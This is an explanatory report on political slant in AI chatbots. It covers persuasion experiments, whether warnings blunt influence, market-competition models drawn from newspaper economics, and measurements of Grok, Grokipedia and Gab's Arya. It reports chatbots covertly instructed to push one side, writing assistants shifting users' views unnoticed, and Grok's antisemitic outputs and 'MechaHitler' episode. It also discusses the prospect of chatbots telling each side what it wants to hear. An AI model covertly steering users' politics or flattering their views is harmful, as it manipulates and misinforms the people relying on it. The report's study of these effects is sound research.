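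The other task concerned subjects that few people know much about, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Participants used the chatbot more like a search engine for this task, and four-fifths began by asking what the subject was. The views of both Democrats and Republicans still moved towards the slant of the chatbot they used on several of these subjects. However, the slants were much stronger than a commercial chatbot's, and Fisher and colleagues even told the model which side to favour on each topic.

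### Chatbots behaving normally

The best test of an ordinary chatbot's influence is in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, a revised version of the study that compared models with members of Congress. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported or opposed four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. Before answering, people either talked with a chatbot for three minutes or had no conversation. Some chatbots had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. Others were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. For these, the researchers chose models whose answers in earlier tests clearly leaned one way on that subject.

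The natural conversations had no detectable effect. People moved an estimated 0.2 percentage points away from the model's side, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. The effect was 10.6 points larger with the hidden instruction than in the natural conversations. Averaged over both kinds of conversation, people moved 3.5 points towards the model's position. In studies that Aldahoul and colleagues cite, campaign advertisements moved people's choice of candidate by 0.7 to 2.3 points, although a vote isn't the same as an opinion on one policy.

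An earlier version of the study reported that a conversation made people 5 percentage points more likely to agree with the model, and concluded that chatbots can influence people who only want information. The new experiment doesn't support that conclusion, and it is the better test because the researchers used only data they hadn't seen while designing it.

Much of the chatbots' slant may never have reached people, so the null result doesn't prove that they resist it. Sixty percent of the conversations with instructed chatbots ended on the side the chatbot was supposed to favour, compared with 50 percent of the natural ones. A model that picks the liberal option on a survey may write something fairly balanced when a person asks an open question. Aldahoul and colleagues found more evidence of this when they gave five other models political questions that real people had asked ChatGPT. AI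 judges rated between 64 and 80 percent of the answers neutral, though the judges often disagreed with one another.

The experiment also measured opinions immediately after one short conversation. The effect of a single conversation probably fades, as the effects of advertisements do, but people use the same chatbot repeatedly. Effects too small for this study to detect could accumulate over many conversations, or there could be no effect, and no experiment this short can determine which is true.

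### Reading about unfamiliar history

In an experiment on history, a normal chatbot did have a measurable effect on readers' opinions (Shu, Karell and colleagues, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, 2026). According to Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), 1,912 people read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that demanded more academic representation for ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read a summary that GPT-4o had written either in response to a neutral request or with a liberal or conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis.

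The readers then gave their views on related subjects, such as whether labour strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summary averaged 3.57, a difference of only 2.5 percent of the scale's length. Because Wikipedia has leanings of its own, this comparison doesn't show how far either text moved readers from their earlier views. The deliberately liberal summaries moved readers across the political spectrum to the left, while the conservative ones mostly affected people who were already conservative.

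Karell expected an even smaller effect, and thinks he would have found none if he had asked about the September 11 attacks, on which most people already have firm views. Firm views may also explain why Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect, since most Americans have heard arguments about gun control for years. If so, an ordinary chatbot's slant has the most influence on subjects its user knows little about, where the user is also least able to notice that something is missing. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two historical events and one model, and both events involve protest movements that the left tends to favour.

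### Does noticing protect people?

The main evidence that it does comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison. Their 2,144 participants each believed something that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, had three turns to change their minds. Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, a quarter read a general warning that AI can be biased, and the rest read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Half of this last group also read facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

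Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no message, and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest warning. The warning therefore reduced the chatbot's influence by about 28 percent, with a margin of error from 16 to 40 percent. Without a warning, 34 percent of people reversed their view completely, compared with 22 percent after the strongest warning. Transcripts show that people who had read this warning wrote and argued more, so they weren't just ignoring the chatbot.

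The general warning had almost no effect, so a notice under the chat box saying that AI can make mistakes is unlikely to do better. People seem to need a reason to think the chatbot is biased against them in particular before they discount its answers. The experiment can't show what happens when a slant favours the user's own side. A liberal who hears that ChatGPT leans left might not discount its answers at all.

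The participants had read about a slant in ChatGPT rather than noticing one in its answers. The researchers could truthfully tell Republicans that Altman had given money to help re-elect Joe Biden, and tell Democrats that he had given money to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Democrats who read that ChatGPT's data leaned right resisted its answers at least as much as Republicans who read the opposite, although most audits find that ChatGPT leans left. Such distrust makes people resist accurate answers as well as slanted ones, and in this experiment it left more participants believing things that economists consider false.

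In two other studies, recognising the bias or being warned about it didn't protect people from its influence. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who recognised the chatbot's bias changed their views as much as those who didn't. But this was a correlation in a small sample, and the people who noticed the bias may have received the most blatant answers. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* provides stronger evidence. In two experiments with a total of 2,582 people, participants wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't realise that its suggestions were biased. Warning them before or after the task didn't reduce the shift.

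The difference may come from what people were doing. Someone who expects a hostile chatbot can argue with it, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did, but a person who accepts a suggested end to a sentence has written the opinion themselves and has nobody to argue with. In support of this, the suggestions influenced people more when they wrote with them than when they read the same material as ordinary text. Warnings may therefore work better for chatbots than for the writing tools built into email and word processors, but nobody has compared the two directly.

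Users who notice a slant, or believe they have, can be less influenced by it in a conversation, but almost three-quarters of the influence remained even with DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning. Providers may also lose business when users notice a slant, since people who read that warning were somewhat less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. A slant that nobody notices keeps whatever influence it has and can't drive customers to a rival.

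Most people will probably hear about a slant from politicians, journalists or the company's owner before they detect it themselves, and reputation can mislead them. In the round Hall's team ran in late summer 2025, Americans rated Grok's answers as more left-leaning than those of the other four major models. A conservative who had switched to Grok because of Elon Musk's complaints about "woke" AI would have moved to a model rated further left.

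## Would a slanted model lose to an equal rival?

A slanted model would probably lose users to an equal rival if most of them disagreed with the slant, noticed it and could easily leave. If the slant suits a large part of its audience, the model can keep those users, and a moderate advantage in quality or price can also win over many who dislike the slant. In experiments, people tend to choose the chatbot that leans their way, so a slant can help a model keep some users as well as drive others away.

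The competition claim depends on several conditions:

- The rival is about as capable as the slanted model and costs about the same.
- Users can see the slant.
- Switching is cheap.
- Users care enough about the slant to switch because of it.
- The rival leans differently.

Even when all of these conditions hold, the claim depends on an assumption about users' political views. A left-leaning chatbot may keep as many users because of its politics as it loses.

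### Should we trust the market?

R Street Institute's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think*, from spring 2026, argues for leaving slant to competition. R Street is a free-market think tank that opposes attempts by Colorado and the Trump administration to influence what models say. It says developers should make their own editorial choices and users should pick the models that suit them, as they do with newspapers and broadcasters. Rival companies' models already answer contested questions differently. If a model's bias alienates its users, R Street expects that "the competitive market will correct that far more efficiently than any government mandate".

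This argument combines a market that removes bias with a market that offers a choice of biases. R Street would be content with either, but someone who wants chatbots to be fair would be content only with the first. The prediction also covers only bias that alienates users, because a company has no reason to remove a slant its users like.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Donald Trump, takes the opposite view in the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026). Most of his essay is about dangerous capabilities and harm to children. His political concern is that a handful of companies control the most advanced models, the largest datasets and the computing power needed to compete. These companies can influence public opinion on a large scale if they have political biases, and foreign governments may press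 them to censor. He thinks social media showed the danger of waiting to regulate, because its dominant companies became almost impossible to dislodge.

Thayer gives no evidence that people have tried to leave a slanted chatbot and failed. Concentration matters to the competition claim only if it deprives users of a rival they would prefer, and Americans can choose among chatbots from at least six companies. But most of these chatbots lean left, so the number of companies is a poor measure of how many different slants are available.

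Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, share Thayer's worry about a few dominant companies. They point out that the European Union's main rules for AI and online platforms regulate how companies build systems and what content they spread, but neglect how the market shapes models. They want competition policy to fill that gap. Economists have long studied whether more competition reduces slant, mostly in newspapers.

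### Newspapers that please their readers

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, show that the answer depends on what readers want. If readers want only information, a newspaper gains nothing by slanting its reports and will be accurate even without a competitor. If they also like to see their beliefs confirmed, newspapers will slant the news to please them.

Slanting in this theory means leaving facts out, not inventing them. Suppose unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. Two newspapers can slant this news in opposite directions without printing anything false. One can run the headline "Recession Fears Grow", give only the new figure and quote a gloomy economist. The other can run "Turnaround in Sight", mention only the small size of the increase and quote an optimist.

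If we leave out the price, what a reader dislikes about a report can be written as

loss = c × (report − facts)² + k × (report − belief)²

Here c measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and k how much they dislike having their beliefs contradicted. The report that makes this loss as small as possible is a weighted average:

report = (c × facts + k × belief) ÷ (c + k)

If the facts are at 0, the reader's belief is at 1 and the two weights are equal, the newspaper will report 0.5.

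A competitor doesn't change this if all readers hold the same belief. Both newspapers report 0.5 and compete by cutting prices. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest foreign affairs as a subject on which a country's readers often agree. By the same reasoning, if nearly all Americans distrusted a foreign government, competition wouldn't stop American chatbots from exaggerating that government's faults.

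When readers disagree, competition can make each newspaper more slanted. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A single newspaper that wants to sell to everyone will aim at a belief of 0. Two competing newspapers will aim at −1.5 and 1.5, beyond the beliefs of their most extreme readers. If the facts are at 0 and each newspaper gives equal weight to the facts and the belief it aims at, the two competitors will report −0.75 and 0.75, while the single newspaper would report 0.

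The newspapers move so far apart because similar newspapers have to compete on price. When one moves further from the other, it loses some readers in the middle, but both can charge more. The higher price is worth more than the lost readers until the gap is quite wide. A single owner of both newspapers wouldn't have this motive, and would slant each one only as far as its readers liked. The motive may also be weaker for chatbots, since many people use free versions.

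Mullainathan and Shleifer find a benefit for a reader who buys both newspapers. Each prints the facts that the other leaves out, so this reader gets all of them. This works only if the newspapers lean in opposite directions, because if both lean the same way, the more slanted one adds nothing to what the other reports. Someone who checks ChatGPT's answer on taxes against DeepSeek's may therefore learn little, since both usually lean left on American questions. The same comparison could be very useful for a question about Taiwan.

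### Do real newspapers behave this way?

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, tested whether American newspapers follow their readers' politics. They identified phrases that one party used much more than the other in Congress in 2005. For example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro then counted how often 1,000 such phrases appeared in the news pages of 433 daily newspapers.

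Right-leaning newspapers sold relatively more copies in the more Republican postcodes of the same area. A newspaper whose slant was one standard deviation away from the most profitable position would lose an estimated 18 percent or so of its variable profit, though this estimate is imprecise. The average newspaper was already close to the most profitable position. Readers' politics explained about 20 percent of the differences in slant between newspapers, and owners explained about 4 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

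Gentzkow and Shapiro checked whether newspapers had shaped their readers' politics instead of following them. They predicted each area's politics from how often its residents went to church, which a local newspaper is unlikely to affect, and still found a relationship between an area's politics and its newspaper's slant.

This is good evidence that customers can influence a product's slant, but their pressure led newspapers to match their readers' views rather than become neutral. Nearly all the local markets were monopolies, so the pressure came from readers who could stop buying the only local newspaper, not from rival newspapers.

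The result may not transfer well to chatbots, because a Texas newspaper can suit Texans, while a chatbot company sells much the same model to everybody. Owners may also have more influence over coverage of subjects that matter more to them than to their readers. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a study in which newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from a 1996 telecommunications law covered it more favourably. AI regulation would be an obvious equivalent for chatbot companies, and few users would cancel a subscription over a chatbot's answers about it.

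### Reputation and capture

*Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), an earlier theory by the same economists, explains why newspapers might slant their reports even when readers want only the truth. Readers can't check a newspaper's quality directly, so they judge it partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. A newspaper that prints something surprising but true can look incompetent, so it protects its reputation by slanting its reports towards what readers expect.

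Under this theory, competition does more to limit slant. Slanting is risky when readers soon learn the truth, and a rival's report is one way they can learn it. Competition should therefore work best on questions whose answers everyone eventually sees, such as who won an election. It should do little to limit slant on the death penalty, where no event will show that a chatbot was wrong.

Competition can also make it harder for a government to silence the press. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006), Besley and Prat consider a government that pays news outlets to suppress a damaging story. An outlet that publishes while all the others stay silent gets the whole audience, so the government must pay every outlet as much as it would earn by being the only one with the story. If that amount is $10 million, silencing two outlets costs $20 million and silencing ten costs $100 million.

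Gentzkow and Shapiro found no sign that incumbent politicians influenced the slant of American newspapers, but they caution that their results may not apply where the press is less free. China's government can require silence without paying for it, and can extend that requirement to each additional chatbot at little extra cost. Because the rules bind every Chinese company, users can't avoid them by switching from one Chinese company to another. People elsewhere can switch to a company that isn't bound by those rules, so the claim about competition is stronger for them.

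### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how quality and politics trade off. It adapts a formula from Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, who simulated users choosing among chatbots. A user's satisfaction with a model is

U = q − α|x − z|

The user's political position is x and the model's is z, both on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The distance between them is |x − z|, and α measures how much users care about it. The original formula has no q, which stands here for everything else that makes a model attractive, including a low price. The chance that a user picks model A over model B is

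P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

Two users with the same politics can therefore make different choices, because people also have reasons that the formula leaves out.

Suppose half the users are at −0.4 and half at 0.4, α is 2, and two equally good models are at −0.3 and 0.3. A left-leaning user is 0.1 away from the left-leaning model and 0.7 away from the right-leaning one. Multiplying the difference of 0.6 by 2 gives the left-leaning model an advantage of 1.2, which the formula converts to a 77 percent chance that the user chooses it. Right-leaning users choose the right-leaning model equally often, so each model gets half the market and neither developer has a reason to change its model's slant.

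If the left model is better by 1.2, that exactly cancels right-leaning users' political objection to it. They then split evenly between the two models, while 92 percent of left-leaning users choose the left one. The left model gets 71 percent of the market even though its slant hasn't changed.

The rival's position also matters:

| Left model's position | Rival | Left-leaning users who choose the left model | Right-leaning users who choose it | Its share of the market |
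|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Equal, at 0.3 | 77% | 23% | 50% |
| −0.3, better by 1.2 | At 0.3 | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| −0.3 | Equal, neutral at 0 | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| −0.7 | Equal, neutral at 0 | 55% | 20% | 37% |
| −0.3 | Equal, matches each user's views | 45% | 20% | 32% |

A mildly slanted model doesn't lose to a neutral one here, because it gains as many users on the left as it loses on the right. It loses if it is slanted well beyond its own supporters' views. The neutral model would do somewhat better if users' dislike grew with the square of the distance between their views and the model's, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory. If that dislike is scaled so that left-leaning users choose as before, the neutral model gets 57 percent.

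The most successful rival in the table accommodates everybody. It would get 68 percent against the slanted model and 69 percent against the neutral one. If users want agreement, competition may therefore reward a chatbot that tells each side what it wants to hear.

The competition claim is much stronger when nearly all users are on the same side. If they were all at 0.4, the left model at −0.3 would get only 23 percent of the market against an equal rival at 0.3. A chatbot with the Chinese government's viewpoint may be in this position when it competes for users abroad. But an advantage of 1.2 in quality or price would raise the left model's share to half. Its share would also be 47 percent if only one user in ten noticed the slant and the rest chose as if the two models had the same politics.

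These percentages come from assumptions and aren't forecasts. The value of α is plausible, since Törnberg and colleagues get values from about 1 to 4 when they fit their formula to real choices. The range is wide because the same partisan difference in choices could mean that people care a lot about a small political difference between chatbots, or a little about a large one.

### What do people choose?

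Those real choices come from an experiment by Michael Heseltine and colleagues (2026), whose results Törnberg and colleagues report. The 1,884 American participants evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use. Some saw the systems' brand names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude.

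The parties' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and by 19.9 points in a later task that paid participants for accurate answers. Participants also had more experience with the systems by the later task, so the larger gap doesn't show that payment increased partisanship. But if people saw politics as separate from quality, paying them for accuracy should have made them ignore politics, and politics still mattered when a wrong choice could cost them money. The reputation theory would predict this if people take agreement with their own views as a sign of accuracy.

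The gaps between the parties are much smaller than the 54 points in the worked example. If there were only two chatbots and the parties had equally strong but opposite preferences, a gap of 19.9 points would mean that 60 percent of each party chose the chatbot closer to its views. A quality advantage of about 0.4, a third of the one in the example, would then cancel the political objection. So politics affected which chatbot people chose, but it was far from the only thing that did.

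People also tended to return to a model they had preferred before. In the experiment, 71 percent did so, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had picked at random among four. Törnberg and colleagues' calculations imply a rate of about 65 percent when the systems had neutral labels and 77 percent when they had brand names. The researchers acknowledge that some of this must be satisfaction rather than habit, but the difference suggests that a familiar name helps a company keep its users.

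A habit that strong would delay the market's response to slant but not prevent it. Törnberg and colleagues translate the 71 percent into a bonus of 1.99 for the model a person used last. In their worked example, a right-leaning user who already uses the left model would have a 69 percent chance of choosing it again, compared with 23 percent without the bonus. Once that user had switched, they would have only a 4 percent chance of going back at each later choice. After many choices, about 11 percent of right-leaning users would be using the left model, fewer than if nobody had habits.

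*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) came closer to meeting the conditions of the competition claim. The researchers built two fact-checking chatbots from the same OpenAI model and gave them opposite political instructions and different news sources. The left-leaning chatbot used outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and the right-leaning one used outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. In one of their studies, 293 participants chose which chatbot to use. Both were free, choosing took a moment, and the menu made the slant fairly obvious by listing examples of each chatbot's sources.

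Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Since 36.2 percent of participants were conservative, the left-leaning chatbot must have received between 61 and 70 percent of all choices. Both chatbots therefore attracted a substantial share of participants, even though each had an equally capable rival with the opposite slant.

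Politics may not explain all of this. More than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot, perhaps because they considered some of its sources more reliable. Participants also had no neutral option, so the study can't show how many would have chosen one. Preliminary research cited by He and colleagues looked at real use and found that Republicans on the social network X tended to pick Grok over the more neutral Perplexity for fact-checks.

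People were much less partisan once they had an answer. In another of He and colleagues' studies, 412 recruits had to use both chatbots in turn. Their trust in true headlines rose by an average of 0.93 on a five-point scale when a chatbot correctly called the headline true, and the chatbot's politics made little difference. When a chatbot wrongly called one false, their trust fell by 0.96. A company can't lose its reputation over errors that its users believe, so the market needs somebody else, such as a journalist or an auditor, to find and publicise them.

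### Would a neutral chatbot win both sides?

Hall's research is more hopeful. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, he reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents didn't seem to want a chatbot that keeps them in an echo chamber. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* concludes that companies can build models that are trusted by people who disagree with one another. If so, neutrality makes a chatbot better, and a neutral one could take users from slanted rivals on both sides.

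Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, however, cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their views, although these chatbots left them less informed. The findings may be compatible, because Hall's participants compared unlabelled answers, while He and colleagues' participants chose a source before seeing any answers. Someone could enjoy a balanced answer and still pick the chatbot that cites Fox News. The choice of source matters more for the competition claim, because people usually choose a chatbot before asking it about politics.

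A company could also offer several slants itself. The Free Systems essay describes an experimental app that first gives a neutral answer to a political question, then offers a menu of ideological perspectives. Users choose the perspective they want, so the model doesn't have to infer it. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Hall says that different models for different political views would make people feel less coerced, but asks whether it is good for people to hear only what they already believe. Rozado has a similar concern about users seeking out chatbots that agree with them.

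In Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory, a menu has an advantage over separate companies because a single owner has no reason to push its products further apart than their users want. A menu would also make the slant obvious and switching almost effortless, though users could still read only one side.

### Do people leave because of slant?

Experiments give people a choice, but in ordinary life they first have to notice the slant, and language can make that harder. As Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out, a Spanish speaker doesn't see what the same chatbot tells English speakers, and most audits are in English. A company that responds to pressure therefore has more reason to correct its English answers than its Spanish ones.

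Americans are a better test because they have heard complaints about left-leaning chatbots in their own language for years. OpenAI has a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats, the opposite of what we would expect if slant strongly affected how people saw an AI company. In Axios's annual poll on companies' reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Axios attributes this to a general change, with Democrats becoming more sceptical of AI and Republicans now more likely to trust most AI companies. A company's reputation isn't the same as trust in its chatbot's political answers, but the slant evidently hasn't stopped Republicans from thinking comparatively well of OpenAI.

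Slant also doesn't seem to keep Republicans away from AI at work. *The Politics of AI*, which uses Gallup's surveys of American workers, finds that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education, and it reversed after also controlling for occupation and industry. The study doesn't cover which models people use, so Republicans could still be choosing different chatbots. Many workers may also have to use whatever their employer provides.

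DiGiuseppe and Robison mention QuitGPT, the best-known campaign to leave a chatbot, which was a response to AI companies' political donations rather than to the chatbot's answers. Donations are easier to report and understand than a slant, which takes an audit to establish. People may punish companies for their politics without checking whether their models are slanted.

The companies also don't seem to behave as if they were under strong pressure from users. Brookings found that mainstream chatbots other than Grok hadn't changed much in response to the new politics in Washington, and that the chatbots from conservative social networks performed unevenly. About half of American voters support Republicans, so a capable conservative chatbot should be able to find a large audience if many of them would switch to it. Even Grok gives exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively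 right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder.

There are at least two possible explanations for this. Users may care too little about slant for companies to make the effort, or companies may be unable to build what conservatives want because the training text pulls every model to the left. The competition claim fails for now either way, but a technical advance would revive it only in the second case.

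### Companies that choose for their customers

Business customers that build products on other companies' models have more expertise than most chatbot users, yet many use Chinese models, whose censorship is well known. This suggests that slant matters little to them. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor.

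In the terms of the worked example, these companies get a high q, and their α may be close to zero, because a model that writes code or helps a customer with a late delivery will rarely have to discuss political topics such as Xinjiang. Their choices therefore show that a model can succeed abroad without losing its slant as long as most of its work has nothing to do with politics, but they don't show that people accept Chinese government positions in political answers.

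That could become a problem if the same model later takes on other tasks. The House chairs, who consider the trend a security risk, warn that removing Chinese models from American products would take years. If they are right, switching is much harder for a company that has built its software around one model than for a person with two chatbot apps.

Boox, a Chinese e-reader company, dropped a Chinese model from the AI assistant on its devices after customers complained about the assistant's censored political answers. The slant was obvious, many of the customers lived outside China, and Boox could replace the model without customers having to buy a different e-reader. A subtler slant, or one that half the customers liked, would have been much easier to keep.

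## Do chatbots built to lean right do so?

Chatbots built to lean right do so only partly. xAI's Grok has moved to the right since 2025, but it takes conservative positions only on some subjects and is similar to other chatbots on the rest. Gab's Arya picks conservative answers on questionnaires, but only one of its 30 answers in the Washington Post's test was exclusively right-leaning. Conservatives who want an alternative to left-leaning chatbots therefore have fewer real options than they would expect from the marketing.

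### How xAI changed Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but early versions didn't lean right. According to Timoneda, a 2023 audit found that Grok leaned left, and xAI promised to make it more neutral. When Sam Altman later asked Grok who would make the better president, it produced an argument for Kamala Harris, Victor Tangermann reported for Futurism.

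Some of the changes that followed were to Grok's system prompt. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites a 2025 episode in which xAI's head of engineering acknowledged an instruction directed against "sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk had also accused Grok of "parroting" the established media, and in July 2025 xAI instructed it to assume that some information from the media was biased. One answer after that change called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

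Grok gave other, much worse answers that month. It told a user that "Jewish executives" dominated the major film studios, and linked this to progressive content (*‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*). It also started calling itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder blames xAI for neglecting safety guidelines while users on X provoked the chatbot. Nobody outside the company can confirm the cause, but the episode resembles Graham and colleagues' experiment, in which training a model on conservative economics also led it to produce race science.

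*Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the system prompt for Grok 4, which instructs the model to be neutral. If a political question forces a certain format or a partisan response, the prompt allows Grok to ignore that restriction and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Most audits force a format, so their results could differ between the app, which uses this prompt, and the programming interface, which may not.

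Brookings cites a New York Times test in which the May and July 2025 versions of Grok answered the same political questions. More than half of the answers shifted to the right, especially those on government and the economy. But when a writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) showed Grok a sample ballot that November, it recommended voting for California's Proposition 50, a redistricting measure backed by Democrats. In March 2026, Musk was still promising that Grok would differ from other chatbots, calling the new Grok 4.20 "BASED", internet slang for being unafraid of giving offence (Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*).

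### Why the measurements of Grok disagree

Researchers have placed Grok at positions ranging from the furthest left of the major chatbots to right of centre. One of the right-leaning results comes from a simulation by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, which used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how chatbots shape political conversations (quoted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*).

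| Test | Version of Grok | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's user study | Available in late summer 2025 | Americans rated written answers | Most left-leaning of five major models |
| Brookings | Available in autumn 2025 | Two multiple-choice quizzes | Further right than before on one, "establishment liberal" on the other |
| PoliticsBench | Grok 4.1 | Role-plays scored for political values | Right of centre |
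| Washington Post | Grok 4.3 | 30 very short answers | 40% left only, 33% right only, 27% both |
| Financial Times | Not given in beSpacific's extract | Simulated conversations | Pushes most people towards the centre-right |

The dates of the results explain some of the conflict between them, since the most left-leaning result is also one of the oldest. But Brookings got its two results from the same chatbot in the same study, so dates can't explain all of it.

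Grok scores further right on PoliticsBench partly because of its tone. Khetan and Khetan count moral certainty as a right-leaning trait and nuanced pragmatism as a left-leaning one, and Grok expressed more certainty than any other model. In their breakdown by trait, Grok scored −17.8 and Claude 27.6. Under their weights, these two traits account for about 14 of the 45 points separating the models. A chatbot that defended a left-wing policy with complete conviction would score further right because of that conviction. Most of the gap still comes from political content. For example, Grok's egalitarianism score was less than half of Claude's.

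In the Post's test, Grok gave both sides in only 27 percent of its answers, compared with 93 percent for Gemini, so someone who asked Grok a single question would usually get one side. Mediaite called Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced models, counting Grok as balanced because its left-leaning and right-leaning answers nearly cancel out.

Whether a chatbot built to lean right appears to do so probably depends most on the subjects it is asked about. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from Sweden's election campaign, and Grok differed most from the others. On introducing a third legal gender, it scored −0.46 on a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), while the other five averaged 0.83. It was also further right on migration and crime. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), however, found that Grok 4.3 leaned towards urgent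 action on climate change and towards Ukraine, much like one of OpenAI's models.

The Financial Times result is also compatible with Grok being a moderate model. Grok pushed most people to the right but drew conservative hardliners back towards the centre. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek similarly moved people towards the centre-left. Burn-Murdoch found that these differences remained after he accounted for the chatbots' tendency to agree with users.

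### Grok's election picks and its encyclopedia

A later version, Grok 4.7, gave much more one-sided answers. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked it and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US midterm races. The researchers asked each question three times, let both models search the web, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Among answers that named a Democrat or a Republican, 92 percent of Grok's named the Republican and 97 percent of GPT's named the Democrat, according to a Taiwanese news report, *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026). Grok refused about a quarter of the requests, so it named a Republican in 66 percent of all its responses, including refusals.

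Grok's lean may come largely from the search results it read. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. When Convovo turned off the search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. Grok therefore gave too few answers to show which way it would lean without the search. The researchers also noticed hidden extra instructions in some of Grok's requests, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), and these could have affected its choices too.

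Few ordinary users would have seen this, because Convovo used the companies' programming interfaces, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the same question. The result matters more for products that other companies build on these models.

Grok's slant reaches more people through Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of American politicians, using a classifier that estimates whether the author of each sentence supports conservatives or liberals. Wikipedia's article on Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, just records that he signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia's sentence about the signing also calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". By this measure, Grokipedia's text was more conservative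 than Wikipedia's for 89 percent of Republicans but only 53 percent of Democrats, and the average for Democrats barely differed between the two.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' ideologies instead of favouring a party. For 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, they estimated

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

where ideology is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. The second term is the exaggeration. But the first term moves everyone to the right, including a politician at exactly zero, and only those to the left of about −0.3 end up further left than on Wikipedia. So the formula contains a modest general push to the right as well, at least relative to Wikipedia. The classifier also can't reliably distinguish an author who shares a politician's views from one who describes them at length.

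Republicans whom Musk supported didn't seem to benefit more than others. Those in races where his political action committee had spent heavily got about the same shift as other Republicans in competitive races, though the comparison involved only 58 people.

### Arya and Truth Search

Gab describes its chatbot Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", and it did seem to lean right in Brookings' test. Researchers asked each question in a new conversation, repeated it three times and entered the most common answer into the Political Compass and a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types. Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both axes of the Political Compass. The Pew quiz classed it as a "faith and flag conservative", the type furthest to the right. Asked to rate the parties out of 100, Arya gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20, while nearly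 every other chatbot gave both 50 or declined.

But Arya's answers differed between repetitions for 42.5 percent of the questions, and it sometimes garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" instead of "Strongly agree". Combining three attempts into one answer hides much of this inconsistency.

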